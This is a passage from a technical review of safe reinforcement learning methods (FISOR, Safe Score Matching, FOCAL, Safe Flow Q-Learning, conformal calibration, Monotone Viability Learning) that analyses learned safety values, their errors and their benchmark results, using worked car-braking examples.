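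*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) applies the same two updates to recordings of extreme driving. It trains only the safety value, not a policy, and describes V_h as approaching the true safety value as τ approaches 1. That holds only if the recordings include the safest actions. If no recorded driver braked harder than 2 metres per second squared, the car would seem to need 25 metres to stop, and no choice of τ would make the state at 15 metres feasible.

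Random disturbances cause another difficulty because training Q_h with a squared error averages over the recorded next states, whereas a worst-case guarantee needs the maximum. If a gust of wind makes one landing in twenty fail, the average can still be negative. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that disturbances may be hard for FISOR to handle.

### FISOR's objectives and action weights

FISOR gives the policy a different objective on each side of the learned boundary. In a feasible state, the policy should maximize reward while putting all its probability on actions with Q_h ≤ 0. In an infeasible state, every action eventually leads to a violation, so the objective leaves out reward and minimizes the worst future violation. In both cases, the policy must stay close to π_β, the distribution of recorded actions.

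Zheng and colleagues show that the solution has a simple form. The best policy is proportional to π_β(a|s)·w(s, a), with these weights:

- In a feasible state, w = exp(α₁·A_r(s, a)) if Q_h(s, a) ≤ 0, and w = 0 otherwise.
- In an infeasible state, w = exp(−α₂·A_h(s, a)).

FISOR estimates the reward advantage, A_r, with a separately trained reward critic. A_h = Q_h − V_h measures how much worse an action makes the future violation than the safest recorded action would. The constants α₁ and α₂, which Zheng and colleagues set to 3 and 5, control how strongly the policy favours good actions over common ones.

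The next table applies the feasible-state weights to the car, with invented reward advantages and equally common recorded actions.

| Acceleration | Q_h | Reward advantage | Weight | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −5 | −0.5 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| −2 | −2.15 | −0.2 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 1.15 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 6.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Without the condition on Q_h, full acceleration would have a probability of 59 percent. The condition therefore acts as an action mask inside the training data. Removing the exponential and keeping only the condition gives exactly the masked distribution π_β(a|s)/Z(s). Zheng and colleagues use that version to imitate skilled but sometimes unsafe drivers whose recordings contain no reward.

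### The weighted denoising loss

Even with a formula for the best policy, we still need a way to sample from it. One common approach is to train an ordinary diffusion policy on all the recordings and steer it at run time with a second network that estimates the weight from a partly denoised action. This network is hard to train because it has to be accurate at every noise level.

FISOR instead puts the weight into the diffusion model's own training. The network still learns to predict the noise z in a noisy action a_t, but each recorded action contributes in proportion to its weight:

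loss = average of w(s, a)·‖z − z_θ(a_t, s, t)‖²

Here z_θ is the network's prediction and t is the noise level. Giving a recording a weight of 2 has the same effect as including it twice, and a weight of 0 removes it. A diffusion model learns to sample from the distribution of its training data, so a perfectly trained one samples from the reweighted distribution. Training doesn't require computing Z(s), because rescaling all the weights in a state by the same factor doesn't change the best prediction there.

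At run time, FISOR samples 16 candidate actions and executes the one with the lowest Q_h. This adds caution but also favours slow or overly conservative actions.

FISOR trains the safety value, the reward critic and the policy one after another, so errors in one cannot feed back into the networks trained before it. Zheng and colleagues compared it with an online reachability method, adapted to offline data, that trains all three together. On the Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, FISOR averaged a normalised cost of 0.10 and a reward of 0.39, while the adapted method averaged 17.13 and −0.08. The adapted method also had a deterministic policy, so the separate training may not explain the whole difference.

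### FISOR on the DSRL benchmark

The DSRL recordings contain a cost for each step but no constraint function. Zheng and colleagues therefore set h to −1 in states without cost and to 25 in states with cost. They chose 25 because FISOR worked best when the average V_h was close to zero.

The value of h in violating states also determines how far ahead V_h can detect a violation. With the paper's discount of γ = 0.99, a state k steps before an unavoidable violation has a value of 26·0.99ᵏ − 1, which is positive for k up to 324. If h were 1 in violating states, the value would be negative for k above 68, so the state would look feasible even though the violation was unavoidable.

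The evaluation used the same settings for all 26 tasks, with three training runs per task and 20 episodes per run. This table gives average normalised reward and cost, and a cost below 1 counts as safe. CDT is a sequence model that takes a target reward and cost as inputs, and TREBI is a diffusion planner steered towards a cost budget.

| Method | Safety-Gymnasium (reward / cost) | Bullet-Safety-Gym (reward / cost) | MetaDrive (reward / cost) |
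|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of all recordings | 0.35 / 6.05 | 0.72 / 10.58 | 0.40 / 3.21 |
| CDT | 0.50 / 4.31 | 0.63 / 2.09 | 0.25 / 1.45 |
| TREBI | 0.28 / 1.36 | 0.56 / 2.45 | 0.13 / 3.18 |
| FISOR | 0.30 / 0.35 | 0.39 / 0.10 | 0.36 / 0.25 |

Of the seven methods compared, only FISOR stayed within the budget on every task. It also earned the most reward of any method within the budget on 20 of the 26 tasks, although on seven of those 20 it was the only method within the budget.

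Zheng and colleagues removed parts of the method on six car tasks to see which ones mattered. The numbers are normalised costs.

| Task | Full FISOR | No training in infeasible states | Gaussian policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button 1 | 0.26 | 4.61 | 0.72 |
| Button 2 | 0.58 | 6.53 | 1.73 |
| Push 1 | 0.28 | 0.86 | 1.21 |
| Push 2 | 0.89 | 3.10 | 4.45 |
| Goal 1 | 0.83 | 4.00 | 2.71 |
| Goal 2 | 0.33 | 5.46 | 2.82 |

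If the values were exact and the policy started in a feasible state, it would never enter an infeasible one, and the second column would match the first. The large increases mean that trained policies enter states that FISOR classifies as infeasible, and that their behaviour there affects the results. For this test, Zheng and colleagues set every weight in infeasible states to zero, which leaves the network with no training examples from those states. The test therefore does not show whether minimising future violations works better there than plain imitation.

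A further test used estimated cumulative cost instead of the safety value to find the feasible region. The average reward on the eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks fell from 0.39 to −0.03 because errors in the cost estimate made many safe states look infeasible. Average cost also rose from 0.10 to 1.12, mostly because of one drone task.

### Safe Score Matching

FISOR can only reweight actions in its dataset. An online policy collects its own data, which contains few good actions to imitate early in training. Safe Score Matching, an online method by Li and colleagues, therefore computes the diffusion model's training target from the critics.

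The target distribution resembles FISOR's but has no π_β, because an online policy can try a mistaken action and learn from the result. In a feasible state, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(α_r·Q_r(s, a)) if Q_h(s, a) ≤ 0, and zero otherwise. In an infeasible state, it is proportional to exp(−β·Q_h(s, a)). Q_r is the reward critic, and α_r and β are constants.

To train the diffusion model, Li and colleagues use the score of this distribution, which is the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the action. The score points towards more probable actions, and the normalising constant disappears from it. It has two branches:

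- In a feasible state, for an action with Q_h < 0, the score is α_r·∇Q_r(s, a), which points towards more reward.
- In an infeasible state, the score is −β·∇Q_h(s, a), which points towards a smaller worst violation.

The network learns to output a negative multiple of this score instead of predicting noise. Since sampling subtracts the network's output, each step moves the action along the score. Training needs only the critics' gradients at one noisy action, which avoids backpropagating through every denoising step, a slow and noisy process. Sampling is approximate because the exact score of a noisy action depends on the noise level, while the training target does not.

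Inside the safe action set, the mask equals 1 everywhere, so it does not affect the gradient in the reward branch. For the car at 15 metres, the reward gradient points towards higher acceleration at −0.1 just as it does at −3, although the safe set ends at 0. Outside the safe set, the target probability is zero and the score is undefined. For their quadrotor and aircraft tasks, Li and colleagues use a gradient there that points towards lower Q_h. The reward gradient then pushes samples towards the boundary from inside the safe set, and the Q_h gradient pushes them back from outside. With finite steps and added noise, some samples can end outside the safe set.

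The method uses V_h, the minimum of Q_h over actions, to determine whether a state is feasible. Li and colleagues estimate V_h from eight candidate actions, one drawn from the policy and seven slightly altered copies of that action. The lowest of these eight values cannot be lower than the minimum over all actions, so for a given Q_h, any error in the estimate makes the method more cautious.

### Disconnected safe actions and the choice of policy

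The two-sided steering example shows why Li and colleagues use a diffusion policy. The safe steering values run from −1 to −0.3 and from 0.3 to 1, with the obstacle in between. A Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation as a uniform distribution over the safe values puts 34 percent of its probability on the obstacle. A Gaussian policy could avoid the obstacle by narrowing around one side, but it would usually do so early in training, before the critic has learned which side leads to more reward. A diffusion policy can keep sampling both sides until the critic has learned which is better.

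Li and colleagues tested the effect of policy type separately by comparing two methods with the same kind of cost budget on a car navigation task. With a budget of 5, the diffusion policy earned a reward of 36.3 at a cost of 1.6, and the Gaussian policy earned 30.9 at a cost of 8.3. The two methods also used different training algorithms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of policy type. Safe Score Matching earned 36.1 at a cost of 1.0 on the same task, so the diffusion policy achieved most of the improvement over the Gaussian without reachability analysis.

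### Results on the velocity tasks

The main Safety-Gymnasium comparison used two of the velocity tasks, in which an episode has 1,000 steps and each step above the speed limit counts as one violation. Each method had five training runs, which lasted ten million steps for RESPO and one million for the others. CAL and ALGD aim for at most 25 violations per episode, while the other methods aim for none.

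| Method | Policy | Constraint | Swimmer (reward / cost) | HalfCheetah (reward / cost) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAL | Gaussian | Cost budget | 31 / 27.9 | 2,631 / 28.3 |
| ALGD | Diffusion | Cost budget | 49 / 6.5 | 2,695 / 42.0 |
| RAC | Gaussian | Reachability | 75 / 14.5 | 5,014 / 391.7 |
| RESPO | Gaussian | Reachability | 37 / 8.4 | 2,323 / 8.4 |
| Safe Score Matching | Diffusion | Reachability | 45 / 0.5 | 2,754 / 0.0 |

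Safe Score Matching had the lowest cost on both tasks, and on HalfCheetah it also had the highest reward of any method that stayed within the cost budget. RAC's reward on HalfCheetah was high too, but its cost was 392 because two of its five runs exceeded the speed limit at almost every step.

These results provide little evidence about the two-branch gradient target, because Li and colleagues used a different training target for the velocity tasks. In those tasks, the method samples candidate actions, weights them by the target distribution and trains the network to predict the weighted average of the noise in them. The target distribution is the same, but the network learns it in a way closer to FISOR's weighted loss. The tasks also don't obviously test disconnected safe sets, since a robot that is moving too fast can usually slow down.

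Violations occurred during training. The robot took random actions for the first 30,000 steps, and cost peaked within the first 100,000. On a real machine, someone would have to prevent those violations by other means.

### FOCAL: one-step generation and one critic per recording

FISOR's repeated denoising takes time, and its exponential weights can magnify errors in the critics. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* addresses both problems with FOCAL. FOCAL learns the safety value exactly as FISOR does but trains a different kind of policy.

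FOCAL's policy is a conditional variational autoencoder. During training, an encoder compresses each recorded action into 32 random numbers, and a decoder reconstructs the action from those numbers and the state. A penalty keeps the distribution of the random numbers close to a standard normal. At run time, the controller draws 32 numbers from a normal distribution and runs the decoder once. On a simulated walker, 1,000 steps took 1.43 seconds with FOCAL and about 18 seconds with FISOR, including simulation time.

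The training loss depends on the safety value of the recorded state and action:

- If the state is feasible and the action is safe, the loss is ‖a − â‖² − λ_r·Q_r(s, â).
- If the state is infeasible, the loss is ‖a − â‖² + λ_h·Q_h(s, â).

The first term keeps the new action close to the recorded one. The second moves it towards more reward in a feasible state and towards a smaller violation in an infeasible one. Each recording uses the gradient of only one critic, so nobody has to weigh reward against safety. FOCAL discards unsafe actions in feasible states, as FISOR's mask does. It also discards recordings in which the two safety networks contradict each other, with V_h marking the state as infeasible and Q_h marking the recorded action as safe. These contradictory recordings made up less than 5 percent of the data in a test on the four-legged ant.

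This loss can move the training target out of the safe action set, whereas FISOR's weights only choose among recorded actions. Suppose the recorded acceleration is −0.1, the reward critic rises by 1 per unit of acceleration, and λ_r is 0.4. The loss is then lowest at +0.1, where Q_h is positive. The FOCAL paper proves that Q_h at the target can exceed zero by at most λ_r/2 times the product of the two critics' steepest slopes. It omits the safety term from the first loss because that term would push the policy away from the boundary and reduce reward.

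### Why exponential weights magnify errors

FISOR sets α₁ = 3, so overestimating an action's advantage by 0.5 multiplies its weight by 4.5, and overestimating it by 1 multiplies the weight by 20. Underestimates do not offset this. If the errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5, the average weight is 3.1 times too high. With a standard deviation of 1, it is 90 times too high, and a few badly overestimated actions can dominate training.

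FOCAL uses the slope of the critic instead of an exponential of its value, so if the critic overestimates every action in a state by the same amount, the direction of the update does not change. In general, the FOCAL paper bounds the variance of the update by a constant times the variance of the critic's error, so doubling the error's standard deviation quadruples the bound. With exponential weights, the corresponding variance grows exponentially.

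The theorem covers exponential weights without an upper limit, while FISOR caps them at 100 in feasible states and 150 in infeasible ones. The cap prevents the explosion, but it also gives the same weight to all actions with an estimated advantage above about 1.5. The constant in FOCAL's bound can be large too, and FOCAL evaluates its critics at newly generated actions, where they may be less accurate than at recorded ones. The argument therefore shows which method degrades more as errors grow, but not which degrades more at the error levels that occur in practice.

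A FOCAL experiment on two tasks supports the argument. Replacing the original loss with capped exponential weights, while keeping everything else the same, made the cost fluctuate more during training and exceed the budget several times. The cost stayed below the budget with the original loss.

### FOCAL's results on DSRL

The FOCAL evaluation also covers 26 DSRL tasks and uses the same budgets as FISOR's, but its selection of Safety-Gymnasium tasks is slightly different. Its averages for FISOR therefore differ a little from those Zheng and colleagues reported.

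| Task group | FISOR (reward / cost) | FOCAL (reward / cost) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 0.33 / 0.39 | 0.47 / 0.39 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 0.39 / 0.10 | 0.54 / 0.17 |
| MetaDrive | 0.36 / 0.25 | 0.35 / 0.70 |

Both methods kept their average cost within the budget on all 26 tasks. FOCAL got clearly more reward than FISOR in the first two groups. The largest difference was on the one-legged hopper, where FOCAL scored 0.83 and FISOR scored 0.14. On the driving tasks, FOCAL got about the same reward as FISOR, but its average cost was almost three times FISOR's.

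The average cost can be within the budget even when a training run exceeds it. On one navigation task, FOCAL's three runs averaged a cost of 0.65 with a standard deviation of 1.10, which is possible only if at least one run exceeded the budget of 1. FISOR must also have had a run above 1 on the walker, where its cost averaged 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.59.

The two methods also select actions differently at run time. Both draw 16 candidates. FISOR executes the one with the lowest Q_h. FOCAL discards those with Q_h > 0 and executes the one with the highest estimated reward among the rest, or the one with the lowest Q_h if none remain. FOCAL's rule might explain some of its extra reward, but it does not explain all of it, because with a single candidate, and so no selection, FOCAL still earned more than FISOR on four of the five tasks tested this way.

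FOCAL also draws less varied candidates near the boundary by shrinking the random numbers as V_h approaches zero. On the navigation task Goal 1, the cost was 0.80 with this adjustment and between 1.36 and 1.63 without it, even though the controller discarded candidates with Q_h > 0 in both cases.

Recordings of violations are useful for reward as well as for safety. When FOCAL's policies were trained only on the lowest-cost fifth of the episodes, they caused no violations on the three tasks tested, but the hopper's reward fell from 0.83 to 0.27 and the ant's from 0.81 to 0.46. With fewer examples near the speed limit, the safety value is learned from less evidence about how close to that limit the robot can safely go.

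*Geometric Control of Out-of-Distribution Shift in Safe Offline RL* directly limits how far training can move the policy from the recordings. Its policy is a normalising flow, an invertible network that turns noise into actions. The first stage trains the flow on recordings weighted by their safety value. The second stage improves the policy by adjusting the noise, and limiting that adjustment also limits the total variation distance between the old and new action distributions. If the first-stage policy proposes unsafe actions with probability p and the distance is at most δ, the improved policy proposes them with probability at most p + δ.

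### Masking in training and at execution

Unlike a mask applied at execution, a network trained on masked data only approximates the masked distribution. The target distribution drops abruptly to zero at the edge of the safe action set, and a smooth network with only a few denoising steps blurs that edge. Li and colleagues say their trained policy only approximates the restriction and does not guarantee safety, although the exact distribution would.

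The chance of at least one unsafe action grows with episode length. If one action in 10,000 is unsafe, about 10 percent of 1,000-step episodes contain at least one, and a single unsafe action is enough to make a violation unavoidable.

Training also applies the mask only in recorded states. Zheng and colleagues point out that their safety argument holds only if the recordings cover the states that the finished policy visits, which offline learning cannot ensure. The mask is fixed once training ends, so the policy cannot account for a new obstacle, such as the wine glass beside the drawer.

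A policy trained on a mask can still work well without any check at execution. On the velocity tasks, Safe Score Matching executed a single unfiltered sample per step and exceeded the speed limit in about one step in 2,000 on Swimmer and almost never on HalfCheetah. With one unfiltered candidate, FOCAL stayed within the cost budget on all five tasks tested this way. Increasing the number of candidates from one to 16 reduced the normalised cost on the hopper from 0.40 to zero.

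The checks in FISOR and FOCAL use the same learned Q_h that defined the mask in training. They can catch actions that the policy network generates by mistake, but not actions that Q_h wrongly classifies as safe. A separate check based on a model of the dynamics could catch both.

If the controller draws again after each rejected action, training on the mask reduces the number of times such a check has to run. If masked training lowers the share of unsafe proposals in a state to 5 percent, the first draw is usually safe, and 16 draws are almost never all unsafe. Even when the average share across states is low, almost every proposal may be unsafe in a few states, so the controller needs a fallback action there.

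## Errors in the learned safety value and how they are bounded

A safety layer that relies on a learned Q_h can make a false acceptance, which treats an unsafe state or action as safe, or a false rejection, which treats a safe one as unsafe. For the car 15 metres from the wall at 10 metres per second, an acceleration of 1 has a true Q_h of 1.15. If the network outputs −0.1 instead, the layer accepts the action and the car can no longer stop in time. An acceleration of −2 has a true Q_h of −2.15. If the network outputs 0.2 instead, the layer rejects the action and the car brakes harder than it needs to.

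One false acceptance is enough to make a violation unavoidable. False rejections mostly reduce reward, but they can also be dangerous, because a layer that rejects every safe action in a state must fall back on an action it has classified as unsafe.

### How the errors arise

In offline learning, recordings without hard braking lead to false rejections, and taking a minimum over unseen actions tends to cause false acceptances. Sparse data near the wall can cause either error, because it makes the critic's estimate of the boundary unreliable.

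Discounting also biases the safety value toward false acceptance. The discounted recursion in FISOR and Safe Score Matching mixes the present h with the worst later value, so its exact solution can fall below the true safety value but never exceed it. This table gives the exact discounted Q_h for the car's unsafe acceleration of 1.

| γ per half-second step | Q_h | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −2.26 | safe (wrong) |
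| 0.95 | −0.64 | safe (wrong) |
| 0.99 | 0.78 | unsafe |
| 1 (no discount) | 1.15 | unsafe |

A γ close to 1 can still discount heavily if the time steps are short. Li and colleagues use 0.999 on their control tasks. Their three-dimensional quadrotor takes 100 steps per second, so the discount factor over half a second is 0.999⁵⁰, or about 0.95. This does little harm if crashes become unavoidable only a fraction of a second before they happen, but more if the warning has to come earlier.

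Imperfect minimisation can make the estimate of V_h too high or too low. A search that misses the safest action returns too high a value, which leads to false rejection. A search over noisy estimates can return too low a value. Suppose eight actions all have a true Q_h of 0.5, and the network's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.5. The lowest of the eight estimates then averages about −0.2, so an infeasible state looks feasible.

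Li and colleagues tested variations of the search on 500 simulated quadrotor flights to a target. The final error is the sum of the deviations from the target in all nine state variables.

| How the method estimates V_h | Final error | Flights with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| One action from the policy | 0.92 | 0% |
| Eight actions from the policy | 1.79 | 0.6% |
| One action and 7 altered copies (default) | 0.32 | 2.2% |
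| One action and 31 altered copies | 0.45 | 0% |
| FISOR's regression | 3.60 | 0.4% |

Eight policy samples gave a larger final error than one. Li and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. The samples may cluster together and miss safer actions between the clusters, which makes V_h too high, or the minimum over several samples may be too optimistic, which makes V_h too low. The violation rates do not establish which explanation is correct, since even the highest rate in the table represents only 11 flights.

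### A margin against bounded error

If the size of the critic's error has a known limit, a stricter threshold rules out false acceptances. Let Q̂_h be the network's estimate, and suppose it differs from the true Q_h by at most ε at every state and action that the layer checks. Then

Q_h(s, a) ≤ Q̂_h(s, a) + ε

If the layer accepts only actions with Q̂_h(s, a) ≤ −ε, the error bound ensures that their true Q_h(s, a) is at most zero, so every accepted action is safe. The state is also feasible if any candidate action passes this test, because V_h(s) cannot be higher than that action's Q_h(s, a). This holds even if the search missed the best action.

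Here is the car again, with invented estimates and ε = 0.5.

| Acceleration | True Q_h | Estimate | Accepted at 0 | Accepted at −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2.15 | −1.80 | yes | yes |
| −0.3 | −0.34 | −0.10 | yes | no |
| 0.3 | 0.34 | −0.11 | yes | no |
| 1 | 1.15 | 0.75 | no | no |

The margin removes the false acceptance at 0.3 and adds a false rejection at −0.3. An action is certain to pass only if its true Q_h is at most −2ε, which here means an acceleration of about −0.9 or less. With a threshold of zero, false acceptances can occur only where the true value lies between 0 and ε.

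An accepted action leads to a feasible state, but the layer may reject every action in that state because all their estimates lie above −ε. For example, if the car is travelling at 10 metres per second with 10 metres left, full braking has a true value of exactly zero, and the layer may well reject it. A layer with a margin therefore still needs a fallback.

The result also assumes ε without giving a way to find it, which is the larger difficulty. The bound must hold for every state and action the layer will ever check, so a small average error on test data is not enough. Test runs do not reveal the true safety value either. A run without violations proves that its starting state was feasible, but a run with a violation may only mean that the policy was poor. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such a bound is hard to obtain, and they kept the margin at zero in their experiments.

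### Safety predictions on three flight tasks

Li and colleagues had no bound on the error, so they measured how well each method predicts the safety of its own policy. They used each method's learned estimate to classify starting states as safe or unsafe, then flew that method's policy from those states. Suppose 500 of 1,000 states are classified as safe, and 490 of the flights from those 500 are safe. The method's precision is then 98 percent, its false-safe rate is 2 percent, and its coverage, the share of states classified as safe, is 50 percent.

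Precision and the false-safe rate always add up to 100 percent, so they are one measurement. Coverage also falls when the method correctly rejects unsafe states, so it doesn't measure how many safe states the method rejected. Because each method flies its own policy, a state counts as unsafe if that policy fails from it, even if a better policy could have recovered.

| Task | Task performance of Safe Score Matching | Its safety predictions |
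|---|---|---|
| Quad2D: a planar quadrotor follows a circle inside a narrow altitude band | Lowest tracking error | Lowest coverage; RESPO had higher precision and coverage |
| Quad3D: a quadrotor flies to a target and stays there | Lowest final error; RESPO slightly better over the last 50 steps | Highest precision |
| F16: a model fighter with 16 state variables settles into a low altitude band | Highest success rate | Highest precision |

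CAL, which uses a cost budget, accepted the most unsafe states on every task. On the F16 task, the two reachability methods with success rates closest to Safe Score Matching's also accepted more unsafe states than it did.

On Quad2D, Safe Score Matching classified the fewest states as safe, but its predictions were less precise than RESPO's. Li and colleagues point out that the circular path repeatedly takes the quadrotor close to the boundary. The low coverage may also come from the estimate of V_h, because on this task they replaced the candidate search with FISOR's regression, which overestimates the minimum and so tends to reject borderline states.

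### Safe Flow Q-Learning

Tayal, Tayal and Prakash (2026), in *Safe Flow Q-Learning*, test the finished policy instead of assuming a bound on the critic's error. Their method learns offline and generates each action in one step. It trains V_h with the same lopsided regression as FISOR, but moves Q_h towards a different target:

max{h(s), γ·V_h(s′)}

This target pulls values towards zero on both sides of the boundary. With γ = 0.99, an unavoidable violation of size 1 that is 300 steps ahead has a value of 0.05, so a small fitting error can hide it. If a car is parked 5 metres from the wall, h stays at −5, but repeated updates raise the learned value to −4.95, then −4.90, and so on towards zero. Over an infinite horizon, the exact solution is zero in every feasible state, and no action would pass the method's test of Q_h < 0. Stopping training early or using finite recordings may keep the values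 below zero in practice.

The policy starts as an ordinary flow model that imitates the recorded actions. A second network, the student, then learns to turn a state and a noise sample z directly into an action a_z. Its loss has a part that always applies, λ·‖a_z − ã_z‖², where ã_z is the flow model's action for the same noise. The other part depends on the student's own action:

- If Q_h(s, a_z) < 0, the loss adds −Q_r(s, a_z), which favours reward.
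- Otherwise it adds Q_h(s, a_z), which favours safety.

Tayal and colleagues describe ã_z as the result of a single integration step, which would bring back the averaging that flow models are meant to avoid. But their settings list ten steps for the flow, so the program may run all ten.

Switching between reward and safety avoids the need to tune a penalty weight. Suppose the car's predicted reward rises by 1 per unit of acceleration. Near zero acceleration, Q_h rises by about 1.1 per unit. A penalty of 0.5·Q_h on unsafe actions then offsets only 0.55 of the reward gain per unit, so training keeps pushing the car to accelerate. The weight would have to exceed about 0.9 to prevent this, and the right weight differs from task to task. With the switch, reward drops out of the update as soon as the student's action looks unsafe. But the update then pushes the student towards the learned boundary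 from both sides, and near that boundary a small critic error is enough to misclassify an action.

The tests covered a simulated boat that must avoid two obstacles in a drifting river and five velocity tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, with 500 starting states per task. On the boat task, Safe Flow Q-Learning had no violations and the highest reward. On the velocity tasks, it had the lowest safety cost, and the highest reward among methods with similarly low costs. Two of the compared methods, FISOR and the flow-matching method SafeIFQL, choose among sampled actions. On the boat task, both needed 16 candidates per step to approach the safety that Safe Flow Q-Learning reached with one.

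| Method | Time per episode, 1 candidate | Time per episode, 16 candidates | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Flow Q-Learning | 0.14 s | not needed | 128 s |
| SafeIFQL | 0.21 s | 0.35 s | 64 s |
| FISOR | 0.24 s | 0.33 s | 113 s |

Tayal and colleagues report a 2.5-times speedup, which matches the comparison with SafeIFQL at 16 candidates. When each method uses one candidate, the speedup is between 1.5 and 1.7 times.

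### What conformal calibration promises

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that use fresh test cases to put a limit on a model's errors. Tayal and colleagues use it to choose a threshold δ ≤ 0 for the safety value. One draws N starting states at random from those with V_h(s) ≤ δ, runs the finished policy from each, and counts the runs k that violate the constraint. Let f be the tolerated share of unsafe starts and β the tolerated chance that the test misleads. If

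Σ (i = 0 to k) C(N, i)·fⁱ·(1 − f)^(N−i) ≤ β

then, with confidence of at least 1 − β, the policy violates the constraint from at most a share f of the states in the set. C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. The sum is the probability of seeing k or fewer violations if the true share were exactly f. When that probability is small, a true share above f would make the observed result very unlikely.

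With no violations, the condition reduces to (1 − f)^N ≤ β. So 300 clean runs show, with 95 percent confidence, that at most about 1 percent of the starting states are unsafe. Three violations in 300 runs raise the limit to about 2.6 percent. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. If the limit is too high, one can lower δ and test a smaller set.

The threshold stayed at zero on four of the six tasks. Calibration lowered it to −0.07 for the hopper and −0.04 for the walker.

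Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, had developed the same test for learned reachable sets. It works for any learned value function, however inaccurate, because the guarantee comes from the runs. A poor value function only makes the certified set smaller. They also showed that a few bad states can shrink this set considerably. For three vehicles that must avoid each other, allowing no observed failures gave a set that was 99.999 percent safe. Allowing some failures lowered this to 99.974 percent but enlarged the set by about 45 percent. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses a conformal test of this kind to correct the safe set of its own learned value function.

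The guarantee concerns the share of starting states that are unsafe. It does not identify those states or bound the error of V_h. Tayal and colleagues state their theorem as a claim about the learned V_h, but their proof bounds the violations of the trained policy, which is the useful result.

Recordings of other drivers cannot serve as the test runs because they do not show what the new policy would do. An offline method therefore needs a simulator or real runs that may end in violations. The guarantee also assumes that δ was fixed before the runs. A designer who tries several thresholds on the same data should divide β by the number of thresholds or test the chosen threshold on new runs.

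### When the calibration no longer applies

Conformal guarantees require the calibration cases and later cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This holds if the cases are all drawn independently from the same distribution. Tayal and colleagues state this condition.

The calibrated bound can fail in deployment if the mix of starting states changes, even if the car and its policy stay the same. Suppose 2 percent of the calibration states combine high speed with a nearby wall. Half of those lead to a crash and all other states are safe, so 1 percent of the calibration states are unsafe. If the car then operates in a narrow depot, where 40 percent of its starts combine high speed with a nearby wall, 20 percent of its runs end in a crash.

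A change of policy also invalidates the bound. The test runs measure only the policy that produced them, so further training, a different number of candidates or a new fallback action requires new runs. Worn brakes or a heavier load also require new runs. Because the successive states of a run depend on each other, a test of starting states does not bound the error rate of the individual checks a layer makes during the run.

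*From Uncertain to Safe* (2025) accounts for an expected shift away from the training data in its calibration. It adapts diffusion models that control physical systems. The training data for these models are often unsafe, so the adapted model has to depart from the data. The method estimates an interval for the safety score that the model will achieve in the real environment, and uses this interval in further training and at run time. This helps with shifts that the designer intends and can measure, but not with unforeseen shifts.

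### Monotone Viability Learning

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid discounting by learning a series of sets instead of a value. The first set, K₀, contains all states without a violation. Each later set keeps only the states from which some action leads back into the previous set:

K_{k+1} = {s in K_k : some action leads from s into K_k}

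The set K_k contains the states from which the system can stay safe for k more steps. As k grows, the sets shrink towards the feasible region. The car 9.375 metres from the wall at 12.5 metres per second belongs to K₀ and K₁ but not to K₂, because even under full braking it hits the wall during the second step.

To learn these sets from recordings, the method gives each recorded step a label of 1 if the step caused no violation and its next state belongs to the previous set, and 0 otherwise. A network learns to predict the probability of a label of 1 in each state, and the method keeps the states where this probability is at least 0.1. The label is still 0 or 1 when a violation is 300 steps ahead, so the signal does not fade with distance.

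A later round can remove a state that was falsely accepted as safe, but it cannot restore one that was falsely rejected. Losing that state can also cause the method to reject the states that lead to it. Wang and Zhang therefore protect a recorded state from rejection if at least k safe steps followed it, whatever the network predicts.

They prove that the learned sets contain no infeasible state if transitions are deterministic and the network overestimates the probability by less than the threshold of 0.1. If the network underestimates by at most 0.05, a feasible state is also protected from rejection, provided the recorded drivers choose an action that keeps the car in the protected region at least 15 percent of the time. When only one driver in a hundred brakes hard enough, the method will probably reject the state, as FISOR does. Like the margin for Q_h, the theorem assumes bounds on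 the network's error without supplying them.

Wang and Zhang compared the learned sets with a grid solution for a car that moves at constant speed and must steer around a circular obstacle. FVI, the third method in the table, learns a value function from known dynamics.

| Method | Unsafe states accepted | Safe states rejected | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone Viability Learning | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 s |
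| FISOR | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 s |
| FVI | 0.21% | 0.91% | 2,985 s |

Monotone Viability Learning agreed best with the grid overall, but FISOR arguably did better for a hard constraint because it accepted no unsafe states. The test system has only three state variables, and its recordings include many random and extreme steering actions, so they are much more varied than demonstrations by careful drivers would be.

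At run time, the method proposes an action using a Gaussian policy that imitates high-reward, low-cost recordings. Two other networks estimate whether the action leads into the learned set, and both must give a score of at least 0.99. If either score is lower, the controller compares ten candidate actions and executes the one with the lowest predicted cost. This is action replacement with a learned check, which could also be applied to actions from a diffusion or flow policy.

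On eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, the method averaged a normalised reward of 0.56 and a normalised cost of 0.04, compared with 0.43 and 0.17 for FISOR. On nine MetaDrive tasks, its reward was 0.58 and its cost 0.03, compared with 0.40 and 0.38 for FISOR. The cost budget was 10 on every task, so a normalised cost of 0.03 means an average cost of 0.3 per episode. Zheng and colleagues used half that budget on these benchmarks.

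Imitation accounts for much of the reward. Without the check, the policy earned even more reward on the Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, but its average cost came close to the budget. Removing the protection for recorded safe states lowered reward and raised cost, probably because more false rejections meant the fallback was used more often. When the fallback chose every action, cost was higher than with the full method.

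### Sampled assurance and computed sets

A zonotope check uses a model to compute the set of states the car could reach. If an action passes, the safety result covers every starting state and disturbance within the stated limits, including combinations too rare to appear in 300 test runs. The result doesn't depend on how often each state occurs, so moving the car to a narrow depot doesn't weaken it.

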